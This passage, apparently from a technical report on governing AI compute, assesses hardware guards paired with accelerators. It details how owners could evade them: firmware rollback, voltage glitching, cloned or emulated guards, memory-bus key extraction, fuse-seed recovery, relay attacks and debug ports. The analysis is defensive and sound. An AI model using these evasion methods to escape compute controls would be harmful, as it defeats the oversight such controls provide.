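Aarne and Petrie focus on a system in which every approver must agree to changes to the rules, because major states would probably insist on a veto. Routine repairs don't need unanimous approval. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different types of firmware update, and the same could apply to guards. Approving a new guard model might require signatures from four of five parties, while replacing a broken guard with another of an approved model might require two.

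The lower threshold would make it easier for two allied parties to sign a second, secret pairing. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar problem with firmware, where a few approvers might secretly extend the life of an old version. They suggest keeping each party's signing key inside a guard processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research. The parties could also keep separate copies of the pairing registry, much like the key tables that Petrie and Aarne propose for cluster formation. An inspector who found an accelerator whose pairing was missing from the other parties' copies would have evidence of cheating.

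No way of sharing the key prevents a chip maker from adding a backdoor. *TNIC* (2025), a design for a secure network card, assumes that the manufacturer, the system designer and the supplier of the circuit design trust one another. Rival states can't assume this. For guard-equipped devices, Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000 and examining the chips physically. If 1,000 devices contain a backdoor, the chance of selecting at least one is:

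1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The inspectors would still have to recognize the backdoor. That may be difficult in an accelerator, which is larger than a guard and has a proprietary design.

Refusing to replace guards would take effect slowly. In the repair example, about 2% of the accelerators would stop in the first year and 9.6% within five years, while new accelerators would never start. Refusing to renew expiring permissions would stop the whole cluster much sooner. The parties could therefore use separate keys for pairing and renewal, so that whoever controls one doesn't automatically control the other.

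### Accelerators diverted before pairing

An accelerator may pass through several factories before it reaches the board that holds its guard. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could divert some components before anyone adds the guard. They consider this harder if the guard is part of the accelerator die, because the factory then makes both at once. An accelerator with an external guard must protect itself until the two are paired. If it worked normally before pairing, a thief could use it without ever pairing it. An unpaired accelerator should therefore do nothing except identify itself, run fixed self-tests and accept a pairing certificate.

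This rule must also apply to chips that left the factory unfinished. A new Caliptra chip has zeros in all its fuses, and the factory adds the key fingerprints later. An accelerator should refuse all workloads while its root-key field is empty. If it skipped the check instead, a chip stolen before the factory filled that field would work without restrictions. The designer could also build the root key's fingerprint into the circuit, as Caliptra does with one of its unlock codes. Every chip would then have the fingerprint from the start, but changing it would require new manufacturing masks.

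Factories still have to run accelerators at full speed to test them. Caliptra opens its debugging connections during testing and closes them before the chip leaves the factory. An accelerator taken from the test line might therefore still run arbitrary programs. Overseers would have to account for every chip until the factory locks it, including those it rejects as defective.

If 100 locked accelerators disappear on the way to the board factory, they do not work, and the authority can use the registry to refuse to pair them. A stolen board with a paired guard is more useful to a thief because it still works, although the guard continues to apply its rules. Aarne and Petrie expect that some owners may falsely report chips as lost in transit and move them to a secret data centre.

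This is a reason to delay pairing until an inspector has confirmed that the accelerator has arrived. Late pairing would also suit Aarne and Petrie's proposal to assign devices to customers at random, which makes it harder for a buyer to obtain a compromised batch. But inspectors would have to visit every new installation. The authority could instead send the certificate remotely, since it contains no secrets, but it would then need another way to confirm where the accelerator is.

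## Making the accelerator refuse unencrypted links

In encrypted-only mode, an accelerator accepts no workload or data over an unencrypted or unauthorized link. This rule makes rewiring useless. The accelerator itself has to enforce it, because a guard can withhold a link session key but cannot stop the accelerator from working without one.

Wang and colleagues distinguish host-type designs, in which software or firmware on the CPU protects the accelerator, from accelerator-type designs such as NVIDIA's H100, whose controls are on the accelerator or on extra hardware attached to it. Either type can protect a cloud customer. But the owner of a governed accelerator can move it to another server or rework its board, and so bypass any control that isn't on the accelerator's own die.

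### What the accelerator must do

An encrypted-only accelerator has seven tasks:

1. **Hold an unchangeable root for authorized guards.** If the owner could replace the stored fingerprint of the root key, they could certify a guard of their own.
2. **Authenticate its peer.** Before it accepts a session key, the accelerator demands a certificate and a fresh signature from the guard.
3. **Offer no plaintext fallback.** If the handshake fails or the guard does not answer, the accelerator stays idle.
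4. **Give the owner no switch.** The mode survives resets, power cuts and changes to any setting the owner can reach.
5. **Boot only signed firmware.** Otherwise the owner could install firmware without the other rules.
6. **Reject old versions.** An outdated version may have a valid signature and a known flaw.
7. **Never export keys.** No command returns a private key or a session key, and the cores that run workloads can't read them.

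Some plaintext is unavoidable during start-up. The CPU uses unencrypted packets to find the accelerator, and the SPDM handshake also begins unencrypted. The accelerator can safely answer these messages as long as nothing sent unencrypted reaches its computing cores or its workload memory. It can also load firmware that arrives unencrypted, because the signature prevents the owner from altering it.

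### How an NVIDIA GPU starts

NVIDIA publishes few details of this process. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu and colleagues reconstructed it for the H100 by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source driver and comparing the results with patents, talks and forum posts. Three small processors on the GPU do most of the security work:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware for the next processor.
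- The GPU System Processor (GSP) initializes the GPU, manages its resources and answers the driver's SPDM requests.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up the protected region of GPU memory, verifies signed commands and wipes memory after use. It also signs attestation reports, and no other component can read the GPU's identity key.

The GPU starts in this order:

1. On boards that have an external root of trust, a separate Microchip controller checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's own boot ROM (permanent start-up code) checks it too.
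2. The driver on the CPU places two firmware images for the GSP in ordinary system memory. One is a first-stage program and the other is the resource manager, which runs the GPU from then on.
3. The driver tells the FSP where the first-stage program is and supplies its hashes, public keys and signatures.
4. The FSP copies the program, verifies its signature and lets it run.
5. The first-stage program copies the resource manager into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it.
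6. The GSP starts SEC2, according to an NVIDIA forum post. This happens inside the GPU, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

In confidential computing mode, the driver and the GSP also open an SPDM session before the resource manager starts. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*, almost everything depends on that session because every later boot command from the CPU is encrypted. The GPU therefore can't finish starting without a session, and a guard scheme could build on this by restricting who may open one.

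The sources disagree about which processor turns the mode on. A 2023 conference talk identifies the FSP, while NVIDIA's patents identify SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because users have to trust both. But anyone assessing a guard scheme would need to know which firmware to inspect. The processor may also vary by GPU generation, since the driver's code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell GPUs.

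In ordinary mode, the host can read and change the GPU's memory and control registers through address ranges on the PCIe bus. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks most of this direct access. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main register range. About 333,000 returned a non-zero value in ordinary mode, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of the remaining registers do, and the researchers tested only reads, not writes. For an encrypted-only mode, NVIDIA would have to show that none of these registers can be used to start a workload or change the mode.

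The encryption has gaps as well. Gu and colleagues identified six routes for data between the CPU and the GPU. The route that carries commands to the GSP encrypts the contents but not the queue's pointers, so an attacker on the host might reorder, repeat or omit commands. SEC2 can decrypt but can't encrypt, so its completion signals are unprotected. The researchers attribute such gaps to older software that NVIDIA has to update piece by piece. Every data route in an encrypted-only accelerator would need the same examination.

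### Who controls the mode

Confidential computing mode is the closest thing to an encrypted-only mode in a shipping NVIDIA GPU, but the machine's operator decides whether to use it. The setting is stored in an EEPROM, a small rewritable memory chip attached to the GPU, and a change takes effect at the next reset. A diagram in Delignat-Lavaud and Rogers's 2023 talk, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, also shows the setting there. Operators can change the GPU's configuration from the host or through the baseboard management controller. NVIDIA's *580trd1 trusted computing solutions release notes* list the script gpu_admin.py among the components needed to enable the mode on Hopper GPUs.

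To compare performance, Asad and Grunseid switched the mode on and off by setting one bit per GPU through a register on the PCIe bus. An owner who wanted to escape a guard could switch it off the same way.

The switch does not harm cloud customers, because they can withhold their data when the attestation report shows that the mode is off. If the operator switches the mode off later, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the host can read it. The owner of a governed accelerator, however, already has the data and wants it processed, so no other party can withhold it.

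A guard could also check the attestation report and withhold keys from a GPU in ordinary mode, but such a GPU doesn't need them. The mode must be permanent to bind an unwilling owner. The EEPROM is unsuitable because the owner can rewrite or replace it. A fuse on the die would be better, provided it overrides the EEPROM.

### Who may open a session

Even a permanent mode would not help if the GPU opened encrypted sessions with anyone. Public evidence does not settle whether current GPUs authenticate the party that opens a session. NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a file in its driver's source code, contains steps that fetch a certificate for the driver "for mutual authentication process" and pass it to the SPDM software. However, the driver includes these steps only if NVIDIA turns on a setting when building it, and the GPU's side of the handshake is in closed firmware. The file therefore shows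 that NVIDIA provided for mutual authentication, but not that any GPU requires it.

The GPU's checks do not keep the owner out, because a modified driver on the owner's machine can pass any of them. Gu and colleagues modified the driver to record its activity, and their H100s still opened sessions with it. If NVIDIA ships the certificate and its private key with the driver, checking the certificate proves only that the other side has a copy of NVIDIA's software.

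The file also shows what a guard's designer would have to change. The function that should verify the GPU's certificates always reports success, because NVIDIA leaves verification to separate attestation software. A guard based on this code would need to restore the check, or it might give keys to a counterfeit accelerator. The driver also obtains the session's master secret, which a guard scheme should keep in the guard or in a protected part of the CPU.

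### Comparison with current NVIDIA GPUs

| Requirement | Current NVIDIA GPUs | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchangeable root for guards | Each GPU has a fused identity key and checks NVIDIA's firmware signatures; no public document describes a root for guards | No known support |
| Authenticate the peer | The driver's code provides for it; the GPU's own check is unknown, and a modified driver passes | Not for a guard |
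| No plaintext fallback | A firewall restricts access in confidential mode; ordinary mode accepts plaintext | No |
| No switch for the owner | The operator selects the mode, and a reset applies it | No |
| Boot only signed firmware | Each stage verifies the next | Yes, by design |
| Reject old versions | NVIDIA describes firmware revocation; how far the hardware enforces it is unclear | Partly |
| Never export keys | Only SEC2 can read the identity key; the driver holds copies of the session keys | Identity key only |

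NVIDIA has worked longest on protecting firmware, which it says its GPUs have authenticated since the Volta generation. Turing and Ampere added firmware encryption, revocation and defences against fault injection, and Hopper added a root of trust on the die. The missing items mostly concern the owner's freedom to choose the mode and the peer, which a cloud operator needs. NVIDIA could probably supply several of them without new cryptography, but it would then be selling a different product.

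### Firmware, boot ROM, fuses and link hardware

A designer can put the encrypted-only rule in several parts of the chip:

| Location | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Updatable firmware | The manufacturer can repair it and add new rules | One flaw, or one permissive version with a valid signature, can free every chip |
| Boot ROM | Nobody can change it after manufacture | Nobody can repair it either, and it runs only at start-up |
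| Fuses | The factory can set a rule permanently on each chip | A fuse only stores a value, and other parts must read it and obey |
| Link hardware | It checks every packet at full speed | It can't tell who supplied the key, and changing it requires a new chip |

NVIDIA is well aware of the danger of relying on the boot ROM. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the boot ROM of its Tegra X1 processor, which Nintendo used in the Switch games console. The flaw let owners run their own software, and no update could fix the consoles already sold.

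The strongest arrangement combines all four. A fuse could connect directly to a gate in each link port, so the port discards plaintext packets from power-on. Only a small security processor could load keys into the ports. The boot ROM would verify that processor's firmware, which would then conduct the handshake with the guard.

If the owner finds a flaw in the GPU's resource manager, they might use it to turn off link protection in a design that relies on firmware alone. In the combined design, the resource manager can't access the fuse or the key registers, so the ports continue to discard plaintext. But if the flaw is in the security processor's firmware, the owner could load a key of their choice, and the link hardware would accept packets authenticated with that key. The code that decides which keys to load therefore needs the most scrutiny, and it should be small enough to review thoroughly.

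NVIDIA's GSP is a poor place for that code. Gu and colleagues extracted definitions for 1,588 resource manager commands from NVIDIA's software, and an owner who controls the driver can try them all. A separate processor might need only a few dozen commands. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on NVIDIA's on-die microcontrollers appears to be formally verified, meaning its developers have mathematically proved that it has certain properties. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of mistakes, but only in the code and for the properties it covers.

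### Stolen signing keys, firmware flaws and old versions

Secure boot protects the accelerator only as long as the signing key stays secret. Anyone who stole the key could sign firmware that accepts plaintext, and every accelerator that trusts the key would run it. In 2022, hackers stole code-signing certificates from NVIDIA, and criminals used them to sign malware. Those certificates were for Windows software, not GPU firmware, but the theft shows that attackers can reach signing material at a large chip company.

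Revoking a stolen signing key is much less effective against an owner than against an ordinary criminal. A cloud operator installs the update that revokes the key to protect itself, but an owner who has obtained firmware signed with that key doesn't install it. The guard can't force the update by withholding link keys, since the owner's firmware no longer needs them. Revocation would mainly protect accelerators that have not yet shipped.

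Attestation limits the damage somewhat. An NVIDIA GPU's attestation key depends on its firmware, so a GPU with altered firmware can't produce the key of an approved GPU, and compliant guards could keep it out of their clusters. But 1,000 GPUs with the same altered firmware could work together, which is the weakness of design B.

A flaw in genuine firmware has the same effect without a theft. If version 7 lets the owner bypass the guard, an owner who already has it will not install version 8. Rollback protection takes effect only after a chip has run the newer version or has recorded that the older one is obsolete. It protects accelerators whose owners have updated and new ones shipped with version 8. The first version shipped therefore matters more than any later one.

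Some evidence suggests that NVIDIA restricts firmware rollback. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that after installing firmware 1.8.0 or later on a Hopper server, returning to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This could mean that the hardware rejects the old version, or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong. An assessor could find out by trying the downgrade on a spare server.

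Rollback protection must also cover the firmware that the driver supplies. NVIDIA usually bundles the GSP's firmware with its driver, so an owner who installs an older driver also chooses older GSP firmware. Gu and colleagues used driver versions 550 and 570 on the same server, but that doesn't show whether a GPU that has run the newer firmware will accept the older one again. If it will, a version counter that covers only the firmware stored on the board wouldn't stop an owner from rolling back the GSP's firmware.

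Several parties could share control of the firmware key, as they could for the root key that certifies guards. This would make the key harder to steal, but the signers could still all approve firmware with a flaw that none of them noticed.

### Fault injection

An owner can also attack the signature check itself through fault injection, such as a voltage glitch, which makes the chip skip an instruction or misread a result.

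Such attacks have worked on server processors. In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used inexpensive equipment to glitch the voltage of AMD's EPYC CPUs, which let them run their own code on the security processor inside and extract keys that AMD uses for attestation. An attack on an NVIDIA GPU could cost more or less, because its power supply and defences are different.

One common defence, which Petrie and Aarne mention, is to repeat important steps and compare the results. An example with assumed figures shows why this helps. Suppose a glitch succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt needs a restart that takes 10 seconds. The average time to success is:

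10,000 × 10 seconds = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

If the chip performs the check twice, and the attacker has to glitch each check separately with the same odds, the average becomes:

10,000² × 10 seconds = 10⁹ seconds ≈ 32 years

The second figure assumes that the two glitches are independent. If one long disturbance can upset both checks, repeating the check adds little, so designers vary the time between the checks or run them on separate circuits. The chip could also wait 10 minutes after each failure. Even with a single check, 10,000 attempts would then take about 69 days. The chip would have to record each attempt before making the check, or the attacker could cut the power as soon as an attempt failed to avoid the wait.

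A successful glitch might last only until the next reset, but the owner could repeat it. If each accelerator restarted once a month and needed 28 hours of glitching each time, the owner would lose only about 4% of its working time. However, they would need glitching equipment on every board, which an inspector could easily notice. A glitch that changed something permanent, or revealed a secret shared by all the chips, would be far more valuable.

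Sensors are another defence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an enclosure could detect voltage glitches, lasers, radiation and rapid temperature changes. A chip can contain similar detectors. Resetting the chip after each detection allows unlimited attempts, while permanently disabling it stops the attack but may also destroy accelerators during an ordinary power fault.

### What NVIDIA's threat model leaves out

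NVIDIA's threat model for confidential computing covers an attacker who installs different firmware or physically removes the GPU. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues explain that modern packages have dense layers of wiring, so these attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

That reasoning is more convincing for a thief than for an owner. A thief who destroys the GPU also loses the data in its memory, but an owner with 10,000 accelerators can destroy 100 of them and still have 99% of the cluster. Those 100 chips might reveal how the boot code works or where to aim a glitch. If all GPUs of the same model share a firmware decryption key, the destroyed chips might also reveal that key, and the owner could then study the decrypted firmware for flaws that work on all the remaining GPUs.

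Keys are also exposed while the chip uses them. Petrie and Aarne point out that even a secret derived from a physically unclonable function has to pass through wires and registers, where an attacker may be able to read it with tiny probes or a laser. This is another reason to give each accelerator its own keys.

The exclusion means that NVIDIA makes no claim an assessor could rely on, though it does not show that the chips are weak. Somebody would have to test them against an owner with a laboratory. The threat model also trusts the customer's virtual machine, which has full privileges to configure the GPU. In a governance scheme, that virtual machine belongs to the adversary, so the software protections would also need testing against attacks from inside it.

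### The trust that moves to the accelerator

With encrypted-only mode, the accelerator is no longer a black box that nobody has to trust. The parties must rely on four things that the guard can't check for them:

| Object of trust | What must be true | What a failure allows | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | No hidden mode, second root key or forgotten data route, including through debug ports | One secret command could free every accelerator | Independent review of the design |
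| Firmware signer | Every signed version enforces the rule, and the key stays secret | Any owner with a permissive version can ignore the guard | Several signers; review of the source code |
| Chip factory | The chips match the design, and the factory sets and locks the right fuses | Some accelerators leave the factory without restrictions | Examination of random samples; a count of all chips |
| Physical resistance | Attacking a chip costs more than its unrestricted use is worth | Owners free their accelerators one at a time, or all at once if they find a shared secret | Paid attacks on sample chips |

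Outsiders can't yet make most of these checks. Gu and colleagues had their own H100 server but could not determine which security processor turns on confidential mode, what most of the exposed registers do, or how the GPU protects some of its data. NVIDIA would have to let the parties' experts inspect the relevant circuits and firmware. For rival states, the hardest part may be confirming that the installed chips match the design the experts reviewed.

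## Detecting counterfeit, cloned and emulated guards

An accelerator that requires peers to authenticate can check them only through the messages they send, so it accepts any device that presents the right certificate and signatures. Cryptography alone shows that a device can use the guard's private key, but not whether the device is a genuine guard or an imitation holding the same key.

### Four kinds of false guard

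| False guard | What the owner has | Does a signature check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | A device with no valid key | Yes |
| Clone | A second guard chip loaded with a copied key | No |
| Emulator | Software that uses an extracted key | No |
| Relayed guard | A genuine guard that answers for accelerators it was not paired with | No, unless the check covers the pairing |

The counterfeit fails because it can't sign the accelerator's fresh random number.

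A clone and an emulator both produce valid signatures, and the accelerator can't tell them apart. The emulator is more useful to most owners because it runs the owner's program, which can approve every request and report any firmware fingerprint. A cheap computer is enough to replace a key-broker guard, but replacing an in-line guard takes hardware that can keep up with the link. A clone, however, looks more convincing to an inspector who opens the server.

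In the relay case, no key leaves the guard. Suppose guard 5678 has a generous licence and is paired with accelerator 1234, but the owner forwards its messages to 100 other accelerators. If each accelerator checks only that the guard's certificate leads to the authority's root key, all 100 accept the guard. A pairing certificate prevents this because it names accelerator 1234, so any other accelerator, such as 1235, rejects it.

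### One shared key or many unique keys

An owner who wants to unlock *n* accelerators pays a fixed cost *F* to develop an attack and a further cost *c* for each accelerator:

total cost = *F* + *n* × *c*

Suppose that developing a way to extract keys costs $5 million, each extraction costs $20,000, and each emulator costs $100. Suppose also that the owner has 10,000 accelerators and that escaping the guard is worth $40,000 per accelerator.

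| Keys and attack | Total cost | Cost per unlocked accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| All guards share one key | $5 million + $20,000 + 10,000 × $100 = $6.02 million | $602 |
| Each guard has a unique key | $5 million + 10,000 × $20,100 = $206 million | $20,600 |
| Unique keys, but software extracts each one for $100 | $5 million + 10,000 × $200 = $7 million | $700 |

If the guards share a key, extracting it once unlocks every accelerator, and other owners can use the stolen key too. Unique keys raise the cost 34-fold, but the attack is still profitable in this example. It becomes unprofitable if half the attempts destroy the guard and the authority refuses to replace destroyed guards. The owner would then spend $205.5 million to unlock 5,000 accelerators and lose the use of the other 5,000, worth $200 million, for a total of about $81,000 per unlocked accelerator.

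Pairing therefore limits each extraction to one accelerator only if every guard has its own key, each accelerator accepts only its own guard, and nothing inside one guard reveals another's key. Even then, a cheap extraction method removes most of the benefit, as the last row shows.

Researchers have already compromised a real system through its shared key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes all hold the same master key in protected CPU memory. They extracted a private key from one node, used it to obtain the master key, and could then read the whole network's confidential data.

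### Attacks on the memory bus

That attack was one of several in 2025 that exploited the connection between a CPU and its memory chips. Confidential computing encrypts the data on this connection, but an attacker with physical access can insert an interposer into it. On the affected server CPUs, the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

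WireTap and Battering RAM targeted DDR4 memory using interposers that cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). WireTap passively recorded ciphertext and built a dictionary that matched it to plaintext. Battering RAM redirected memory addresses, which let attackers read and change memory that Intel's SGX protects. Intel acknowledges that attackers can use both methods against SGX attestation keys.

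TEE.fail extended the passive attack to the newer DDR5 memory, using second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attack exploits a weakness of ECDSA, a common signature algorithm. To sign a message with hash *h*, the CPU chooses a secret random number *k*, computes a value *r* from it, and publishes *r* together with:

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* × *d*) mod *q*

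Here *d* is the private key and *q* is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns *k* can solve for the private key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*s* × *k* − *h*) mod *q*

The CPU processes *k* in small pieces and reads a table entry from memory for each piece. Because the encryption is deterministic, the ciphertext reveals which entry the CPU read. Chuang and colleagues observed a single signing operation on a fully updated machine and recovered a key that certifies an Intel CPU's attestations. The key let them sign false attestations on any computer.

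These attacks don't work on a guard that keeps all its code and data in memory on its own die, because it has no memory bus to tap. A guard with external memory and the same type of encryption would be vulnerable. The attacks also threaten a key-broker guard that shares the host link's keys with a protected component of the CPU, because an owner who can forge that component's attestation could get a genuine guard to send them the keys.

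Intel considers such attacks out of scope and does not plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. It says a memory-integrity mode on newer processors offers additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The estimated equipment cost has fallen by a factor of about 170, which is another reason to distrust any confident figure for *c*.

### Attacks on small security chips

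AMD's Secure Processor, an Arm microcontroller inside EPYC server CPUs with its own boot ROM and fuses, is a closer comparison for a guard. It signs attestation reports with a key that depends on the firmware version. To derive this key, the chip hashes a secret root seed repeatedly, using fewer rounds for newer firmware. Newer firmware can therefore compute the keys of older versions, but older firmware can't reverse the hash to obtain newer keys.

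Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from a first-generation chip of this type using software alone. They first exploited a flaw in how the boot ROM decrypts firmware, which AMD had briefly disclosed in 2021, to run their own code on the processor. They then found that AMD had protected the seed's fuses against reading but not against writing. One of their two methods recovers the seed bit by bit:

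1. Record the signing key that the chip currently derives from the seed.
2. Set one fuse bit to 1 and restart the machine.
3. Compare the new signing key with the old one. If it changed, the bit was originally 0; if not, it was already 1.
4. Repeat for all 256 bits.

If each restart took five minutes, the whole process would take about 21 hours, and an owner could run it on thousands of machines at once. An attacker who has the seed can forge reports for any firmware version, so updating the firmware no longer restores trust in that chip.

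Much of this result also applies to a guard, since the owner of a governed accelerator can rewrite external firmware storage and restart the machine at will. The result doesn't show that every small processor has such a flaw. Shen and Qin recommend write protection for the fuses and error checks on their contents, which AMD had designed for the seed but left disabled. A new guard could include both.

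Certified chips have also leaked keys. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted an ECDSA key from the Infineon secure element in YubiKey 5 login tokens by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The time the chip took to compute an inverse such as *k*⁻¹ depended on secret values. According to NinjaLab, Roche's company, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. It also affected two newer Infineon products, one of them a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys in many computers.

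Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* puts Roche's equipment at €11,000. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) also lists the YubiHSM 2, a module for storing server keys, among the affected devices. The attack applies almost directly to a guard built around such a chip, because the guard must sign messages regularly and the owner can measure it for as long as they like. The equipment is reusable, so the cost per guard is mainly labour and any guards damaged.

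The devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating have a better public record, although their makers publish little about their defences. EUCLEAK suggests that an assessor should treat a certificate as evidence about the attacks the evaluators tried, and pay for new attacks on the guard itself.

### Borrowed reports and relayed messages

Chuang and colleagues also defeated GPU attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and then ran workloads with no protection. According to the press article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, this worked because NVIDIA's reports are not bound to a particular virtual machine. A guard that trusted such a report could send link keys to the wrong accelerator.

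*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The protected virtual machine places the GPU's report inside the CPU's signed attestation and repeats the check about every 72 minutes. An owner who has extracted the CPU's attestation key can still sign any combination of reports.

A guard scheme can avoid depending on the CPU because, in SPDM, the accelerator signs the key exchange itself. If the owner obtains a signature from accelerator 1234 to use with an unapproved accelerator, the unapproved accelerator still can't compute the session key, because only accelerator 1234 can. The guard's signature should cover the same exchange and both devices' identities.

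Neither signature shows where the devices are. An owner could move accelerator 1234 to a secret site and forward its messages to its paired guard at the declared site. If the guard is a key broker, an ordinary internet connection could carry these messages. The guard would still apply its rules, but an inspector at the declared site would not find the accelerator. An in-line guard makes this harder, because the owner would have to forward all the link's traffic.

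Timing the replies helps only when the accelerator is far away. If the time it takes to sign varies by 10 microseconds, the accelerator could be a kilometre away without a noticeable delay, because a signal in optical fibre makes the 2-kilometre round trip in about that time.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second root of trust to show where a protected virtual machine runs. It links the CPU's attestation to one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, so that both must come from the same machine. This assumes that the provider won't attack its own hardware, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh the gain. In a governance scheme, the data-centre operator may be the adversary, so a regulator or treaty inspectorate would have to certify the second device and seal it in place.

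### Unclonable functions and tamper response

A guard that derives its key from a physically unclonable function has no stored key for an attacker to scan when the power is off. But "unclonable" describes only the function's physical structure. An owner who obtains the derived key while the guard is using it can load that key into an emulator.

Petrie and Aarne describe a "strong" version that can generate many different keys, so the guard doesn't have to expose the same one repeatedly. This doesn't help with stored data, which the guard must decrypt with the same key each time. They also suggest arranging the casing so that nobody can reach the sensitive wires without destroying the structure that produces the key. Neither measure would stop malicious firmware from reading a key or the signing circuit from leaking it through its emissions.

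Tamper response makes probing risky and keeps electromagnetic sensors away from the chip, which raises the cost of attacking each guard. A purely software attack doesn't trigger it. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate if the signal stops. But once the owner has the guard's key, an emulator can keep sending the signal.

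### Counters that expose duplicates

A guard can number every message it signs for the authority. Suppose an owner copies a guard after message 500. If the original and the copy each send a different message 501, the authority knows that two devices hold the key.

The authority could strengthen this test by sending the guard a random value at each contact, which the guard must include in its next message. A copy that had not received the latest value would then fail at its next contact. But an owner who controls an emulator can keep it synchronized with the guard by passing it each new value.

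Counters also fail to detect a copy that never contacts the authority or that replaces the original. Pairing makes replacement more likely, because a copied guard works with only one accelerator and the owner has little reason to run both guards. Counters are therefore most useful when a key works with many accelerators, which a good pairing scheme prevents.

### Revocation over the owner's network

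When the authority learns that somebody has stolen a guard's key, it can revoke the pairing, but the owner can block the notice. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, observes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location. The accelerator must therefore treat silence as a reason to stop:

1. The accelerator generates a random number, and the owner forwards it to the authority.
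2. The authority signs a statement that contains this number and confirms that the pairing is still valid.
3. The accelerator checks the signature and the number. It stops work if no valid statement arrives in time.

Replaying an old statement is almost certain to fail because, by Petrie's calculation, a 128-bit random number has about a 10⁻²⁵ chance of matching any of 36 trillion earlier approvals. The accelerator must make this check itself, because an emulator would attest to its own key. Short-lived link keys also limit how long a stolen session key remains useful.

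Revocation still depends on somebody noticing the theft. It is also poorly suited to a flaw like EUCLEAK, which affects every guard of the same model. The authority could revoke all of those guards, which would stop honest owners' accelerators, or leave them valid while it replaces them.

### Inspection

An inspector can look for substitutes that the accelerator can't detect. The inspector has to disconnect the guard from the network, examine the chip and casing, and confirm that the accelerator listed in the registry is beside the guard. Asking the guard to sign a random number isn't enough, since an emulator with a stolen key can sign it too.

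Checking a sample catches large violations more easily than small ones. If the owner has replaced 1,000 of 10,000 guards, a random sample of 50 will include at least one substitute with a probability of:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

If the owner has replaced only 100, the probability falls to about 39%. The inspector must also choose the sample on the spot, or the owner could put the original guards back before the visit.

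Some extraction methods would make that harder. Shen and Qin's bit-by-bit method changes each 0 in the seed to 1 as it reads the seed, so the original chip can no longer produce its own signatures. If the owner puts that chip back in the server, it will fail an inspector's direct test. Stealing the key through electromagnetic emissions leaves the chip working, so the inspector would have to find physical signs that somebody had opened the casing.

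## Closing debug, test and management interfaces

Design C protects the links that normally carry programs and data, but an accelerator has other connections. Factories use them to test the chip, data-centre operators use them to monitor it, and manufacturers use them to find out why it failed. If one of these connections gives the owner access to the accelerator's memory and computing cores, the owner can bypass the encrypted links and the guard that holds their keys.

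### Interfaces that link encryption does not cover

JTAG, named after the Joint Test Action Group, is a port of four or five pins through which test equipment shifts bits into and out of a chip. Its basic function, boundary scan, reads and sets the chip's pins so that a board factory can find bad solder joints. On many chips, engineers can also use the port to access internal registers and memory, or to halt a processor and step through its program. Factory test equipment can often reach most of the chip's circuits.

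The baseboard management controller communicates with other components over low-speed buses. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, technicians can use it to operate the server remotely, control its power, update firmware and read a GPU's temperature and performance counters.

The table shows what each interface could do on an accelerator whose designer had not closed it.

| Interface | Carry a workload? | Change the security mode? | Reveal a key? |
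|---|---|---|---|
| JTAG and factory test access | Yes, if it reaches memory and the computing cores | Yes, if it can set the register that holds the mode | Yes, if it can read the registers that hold keys |
| Management controller and its buses | Only if they can write to workload memory and start a program | Yes, if they can change the GPU's configuration | Only through a firmware flaw |
| Firmware flash | No, if the accelerator runs only signed firmware | Yes, if the flash holds the mode setting | Only if the manufacturer stores secrets there |
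| Control registers visible to the host | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they expose a key or the memory that holds it |
| Performance counters | No | No | Possibly, by showing how a security processor handles its key |
| Manufacturer repair modes | Yes, if the computing cores keep working | Yes | Yes, unless the chip first blocks access to its keys |

An owner can combine interfaces, for example by using JTAG once to switch off encrypted-only mode and then sending all their work over PCIe at full speed.

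### How much a slow port can carry

Most of these interfaces are thousands of times slower than PCIe, so they may seem too slow to matter. Suppose a management bus has a 1 MHz clock and needs nine cycles per byte, which allows about 100 kilobytes per second after overhead. Suppose also that a debug port moves one bit per cycle of a 50 MHz clock, or 50 megabits per second. The owner wants to load a model with 100 GB of weights, which would fit in the 183 GB of usable memory that Asad and Grunseid give for a B200. Over the management bus, this takes:

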